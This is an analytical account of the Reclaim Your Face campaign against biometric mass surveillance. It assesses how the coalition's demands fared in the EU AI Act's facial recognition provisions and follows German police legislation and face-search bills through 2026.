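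Participants who read about live identification supported a ban about as much as those who read about recorded footage, although the AI Act treats the two very differently. Kieslich and Lünich could not tell whether people considered both equally risky or did not see the distinction. Either way, the result suggests that the petition lost little public support by failing to separate them.

Beliefs about discrimination mattered much more. Participants who scored one point higher on the belief that the technology discriminates scored about half a point higher on support for a ban. Those who had more trust in the police or in AI were less supportive. People who had heard of the AI Act were more in favour of a ban, but they may have been more critical of the technology to begin with. These correlations do not prove that a campaign could win people over by talking about discrimination, but they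 fit EDRi's decision to work closely with anti-racist and Roma groups better than they fit an appeal to privacy alone.

Kieslich and Lünich also point to earlier German surveys in which AI was not a prominent concern, most people were barely aware of the ethical questions it raises, and few considered it important when deciding how to vote. This is probably the most useful evidence of weak demand. Many people may say they dislike facial recognition in public when asked, but still not look for a petition against it, find their identity card and fill in a form. EDRi added that most EU citizens do not know they can sign an ECI. Advertising would have helped most with these people, so the campaign's refusal to use it probably hurt it more than it would have hurt a campaign for a better-known cause.

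## From the petition to the AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two months after signing opened, which gave the coalition a second route to a ban. It could ask the European Parliament to add a ban to the proposal instead of persuading the Commission to draft a new law. The Council, which represents the national governments, would still have to agree to the final text.

By May 2022, Reclaim Your Face had five demands for Parliament. It wanted the Act's ban on remote biometric identification (RBI) to cover private as well as public users and retrospective as well as live identification, and it wanted the exceptions deleted. It also called for an end to discriminatory biometric categorisation, which sorts people by characteristics such as ethnicity, and for action on the risks of emotion recognition, which infers feelings from a face or voice.

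### What became of the five demands

| Demand | Commission proposal, April 2021 | Parliament's position, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover private users | Ban on live RBI for law enforcement only | Ban on live RBI for everyone | Ban on live RBI for law enforcement only |
| Cover retrospective RBI | No ban, but rules for high-risk systems | Ban, except for serious past crimes with a court's prior approval | No ban, but rules for high-risk systems and some extra conditions |
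| Delete the exceptions for live RBI | Three groups of exceptions | No exceptions | Three groups of exceptions |
| Stop discriminatory categorisation | No ban, but a duty to inform people | Ban for sensitive or protected characteristics | Ban for some characteristics, with an exemption for police |
| Address emotion recognition | No ban, but a duty to inform people | Ban in policing, border control, workplaces and education | Ban in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons |

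Parliament came close to giving the coalition what it wanted. In the plenary vote, conservative members tried to restore exceptions for the police and lost. But Parliament then had to agree on a text with the Council, and in their December 2023 deal it gave up most of what it had added on policing. On remote identification, the final Act is much closer to the Commission's proposal than to Parliament's position.

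The coalition got part of what it wanted on categorisation and emotion recognition. The Act prohibits systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion or sexual orientation. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024) points out that this list omits gender, health and disability. Police and border authorities may still use emotion recognition, so the Act does not prohibit automated lie detectors like the one in the iBorderCtrl trial.

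EDRi also argued that the Act already prohibits remote identification by anyone other than the police. This is a generous reading, because the ban on live identification applies only to law enforcement. A supermarket that scans its customers has to comply with the GDPR, but the campaign wanted a new law partly because of the GDPR's exceptions.

Article 5 contains one gain that was not among the five demands. It prohibits AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting facial images from the internet or surveillance cameras. Parliament added this ban, which the Commission had not proposed. It matches the word "online" in the petition's annex and describes what Clearview AI does. It is probably the part of the final Act closest to the petition.

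### When the police may still identify people

The prohibitions have applied since February 2025. Police may use live identification in public only where it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- searching for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
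- finding a person suspected of one of 16 kinds of serious crime, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

The list of crimes includes murder, rape and armed robbery. The Commission had proposed a list of 32, with a threshold of three years, so the negotiations narrowed this exception. *Für öffentliche Räume ohne automatisierte biometrische Erkennungssysteme*, a motion to the German parliament by Vogtschmidt, Bünger and colleagues (2026), described the exception as covering people merely suspected of a criminal offence. That overstates its scope, because it would not cover a shoplifting suspect.

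The police can use these exceptions only if their member state has passed a law allowing live identification. A member state may allow fewer uses than the Act does, or none. The police must then assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system, and get approval from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency, they can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours.

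The Act also allows the police to use the technology only to confirm the identity of a specific person they are looking for. So a search with a watchlist can count as targeted, which the petition had not made clear.

The rules for recorded footage are looser. Police need approval within 48 hours when they search footage for a known suspect, but not when they use the software to identify an unknown suspect for the first time on the basis of facts directly linked to the crime. If a camera films a masked man throwing a stone at a demonstration, and he takes off the mask further down the street, the police could run his face through a database without approval under the Act, though national law might require it. Vogtschmidt and colleagues add that the line between live and retrospective identification is unclear. To prevent evasion, the Act counts identification after a short delay as live, but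 it does not specify how short the delay must be.

The Act does not apply to national security, the military or defence. EDRi objects that the Act's definition of publicly accessible spaces leaves out borders and migration detention centres.

In March 2026, the EU was negotiating amendments to the Act in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Vogtschmidt and colleagues, all members of the Left party, wanted the German government to use these talks to seek an EU-wide moratorium on live and retrospective recognition in public spaces. They also wanted a national ban, which the Act permits. The government's bill to implement the Act contained no restrictions on remote identification.

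### How much credit the coalition can claim

Reclaim Your Face claims to have influenced the Act from the first draft. Before April 2021, it wrote to members of the European Parliament about the petition, and they asked the Commission to include a ban in its proposal. The campaign then credited itself with getting "a mention of a ban" into the text.

The Commission had already considered a ban on facial recognition in public spaces before the campaign began. A draft paper that leaked in January 2020 included the option of a ban lasting three to five years, but the Commission dropped it from the version published the following month. The campaign may have helped to bring the idea back.

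There is better evidence that the campaign influenced Parliament. In May 2022, member groups from Italy, Germany, France and Belgium met Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, and Birgit Sippel, another member working on it. The campaign also sent an open letter signed by 53 organisations. After the meeting, Tudorache announced that he would personally table amendments for a more comprehensive ban. His promise mattered because he was a liberal and could not count on his whole group to want such a ban. Parliament's position a year later contained one.

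The campaign's own account also attributes Tudorache's decision to the views he had heard from colleagues in most of Parliament's political groups. Many of those colleagues already agreed with the campaign, since Parliament had called for a ban in a non-binding resolution in October 2021, seven months before the meetings. The campaign had been lobbying for almost a year by the time of the resolution and may have influenced it too. At most, the sequence of events suggests that the campaign helped a majority that was already forming.

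Other organisations also pressed for restrictions. The campaign lists the data protection authorities' June 2021 call for a ban among its successes, but the Commission had asked the authorities for their opinion on the proposal, so they would have had to comment on facial recognition even without a petition. Vogtschmidt and colleagues also mention warnings from the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights and more than 200 non-governmental organisations worldwide.

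Almost all the evidence for the coalition's influence comes from the coalition itself. It reported that an insider at the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, had called its petition the "most politically powerful ECI ever". The insider is anonymous and gave no reasons that anyone could check. A statement by Tudorache or Benifei about what had changed their minds would be much stronger evidence.

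The CCC's contribution is even harder to determine. The campaign did not name the German groups that met the negotiators, and none of these accounts separates the CCC's effect on the Act from that of its partners. The club's strongest claim to influence concerns the ban on scraping faces from the internet, because Matthias Marx's complaint against Clearview had drawn attention to the problem early. But other groups had complained about the company in five countries by May 2021, and Parliament could have learned about the problem from any of them or from the newspapers.

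### A promise in the German coalition agreement

In November 2021, the Social Democrats (SPD), the Greens and the liberal FDP agreed to form a German government. Their coalition agreement promised to rule out biometric recognition in public spaces under EU law and rejected the use of biometric recording for surveillance. The campaign counted this as a success and called the commitments the strongest in Europe so far.

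The agreement was close to the demands of Reclaim Your Face, whose German groups had been campaigning all year. But the Greens and the FDP had their own history of opposing state surveillance, and the campaign did not describe any contact with the negotiators.

The promise had little effect on the final Act. Germany could not have imposed a ban on the other governments, many of which wanted the police to have more freedom. But after the ban failed, Germany joined the other 26 governments in endorsing the final text, including its exceptions, in February 2024. It is less clear how hard German officials had argued for a ban before that.

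### Two verdicts on the result

Reclaim Your Face's *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance* (2024) called the Act's bans "full of holes". In it, Ella Jakubowska of EDRi wrote that no EU country had ever explicitly allowed live facial recognition in public, and that the Act was a step towards legalising it. She still welcomed the principle that some AI systems are unacceptable in a democracy, which industry and conservative lawmakers had resisted.

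Lawmakers who wanted exceptions see the same provisions as the purpose of the law. In the SPD-Fraktion's press release on the new German police law, *Das Bundespolizeigesetz bekommt einen lange überfälligen Modernisierungsschub* (2026), the SPD's Sebastian Fiedler defended using AI where it could save lives. He named terrorist threats, kidnappings, human trafficking and missing people in mortal danger, which are much the same cases as in Article 5.

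Both sides have a point, because they compare the Act with different things. Before the Act, a national parliament could try to authorise live facial recognition for many more purposes, subject to the courts and to EU data protection law. The Act took away some of that freedom, but it also gave governments that want the technology a list of EU-approved purposes, and they can present a national law based on that list as moderate. The coalition had predicted that the Act could become a "blueprint" for mass surveillance, and developments in Germany have since provided some evidence for this.

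### Germany after the Act

In May 2024, EDRi saw strong signs of support in Germany and Austria for keeping the Act's exceptions out of national law. But later that year, after several terrorist attacks, the German government, which had promised to rule out biometric recognition, presented a "security package" with new search powers for the police. *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig* (Koever, 2026) reports that the package failed in the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, and that the government collapsed before it could try again.

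The states acted without waiting for a federal law. In summer 2025, Hesse began regular live face recognition around Frankfurt's main station, which Vogtschmidt and colleagues described as a breach in the dam. Schwarzbeck (2026) noted in a hostile commentary, *Einer Demokratie unwürdig*, that only Mannheim had previously used automated video surveillance. Mannheim's system analyses behaviour but does not identify people.

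The Federal Police, which had run the Südkreuz trial, came next. Attempts to reform the force's powers had failed in 2021 and 2024, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Reform des Bundespolizeigesetzes*. When the new government of conservatives and Social Democrats tried again, the Bundestag's interior committee added live biometric recognition to the bill. The force may use it, for example, to avert an urgent danger to life or to find certain missing persons, generally with a judge's order. The law also allows software to search video for weapons and unusual movements.

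taz's *Bundestag beschließt Live-Gesichtserkennung* (2026) reported the Bundestag's vote of 10 July as a decision for live facial recognition, but the vote turned out not to be final. The law needed a majority of all members, at least 316 votes, and nobody had established whether it had one. According to abgeordnetenwatch's *Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes*, the Bundestag repeated the vote on 25 September and passed the law by 322 to 134, with 118 abstentions. The Greens and the Left voted against it, and so did three members of the far-right AfD. The Bundesrat approved the law as well, Rhein-Zeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026) reported the same day.

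The SPD had helped to legalise at federal level what it had promised five years earlier to rule out. The German law's conditions closely follow the AI Act's exceptions, as the Reclaim Your Face coalition had feared. But the Act probably did not cause the law, since an interior minister already wanted facial recognition at stations in 2018, and without the Act the law might have gone further.

### Searching the internet for faces

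Three more bills would let the police compare a photograph of a wanted person with pictures on the internet, including social media, and analyse large amounts of data automatically. The government also wants the migration office to identify asylum seekers by facial recognition. The Bundestag debated the bills for half an hour at their first reading on 8 July 2026 and sent them to its committees. The interior committee heard experts on 21 September, when the bills were still pending.

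*Mehr als 167.000 Unterschriften gegen das Überwachungspaket* (Baack, 2026) reports that AlgorithmWatch, one of Reclaim Your Face's campaign partners, collected more than 167,000 signatures against the bills in under three months. That is more than twice what the European petition had gathered across the EU. The two totals are not directly comparable, because an ordinary petition does not have to meet an ECI's requirements on personal data. A specific bill with a minister's name attached may also be easier to campaign against than a general practice.

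The opposition is divided over a full ban. The Left rejects biometric mass recognition altogether, while the Greens would allow online photo searches under certain conditions.

At the September hearing, nearly all the experts except the police representatives wanted changes, and some wanted the plans dropped. Markus Löffelmann, a law professor at a federal college for public administration, rejected the government's view that earlier constitutional rulings on video surveillance and number-plate scanning could justify searching for faces. He considered facial data more sensitive and the safeguards inadequate. Alexander Poitz of the police union GdP replied that authorities could retrieve sensitive data only for a specific reason and under set conditions.

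Such a search may not be possible without breaking the AI Act. To find a face quickly among billions of pictures, software needs a database of templates made in advance, and the Act prohibits building one by indiscriminate scraping. An expert report for AlgorithmWatch in 2025 concluded that a search without a database was not feasible. The Bundestag's research service largely agreed in January 2026, but said the prohibition might not apply if, for instance, the police built the database for a targeted investigation or without using AI. The prohibition also covers only faces, not voices or gait.

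As a simpler solution, Martina Link, vice-president of the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA), proposed at the hearing that the police use an outside provider such as PimEyes, so that they would not have to collect and store the pictures themselves. Koever objects that the providers' own databases violate the Act, which would mean that the police were relying on a company to do what the law forbids them to do.

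The CCC's membership in Gesichtserkennung stoppen ("stop facial recognition"), a German alliance against the technology, is unconfirmed, but the club called for a ban in 2024. If Marx wins the PimEyes lawsuit, which the club supports, the BKA could find it much harder to justify using the company, even if the Bundestag passes the bills.
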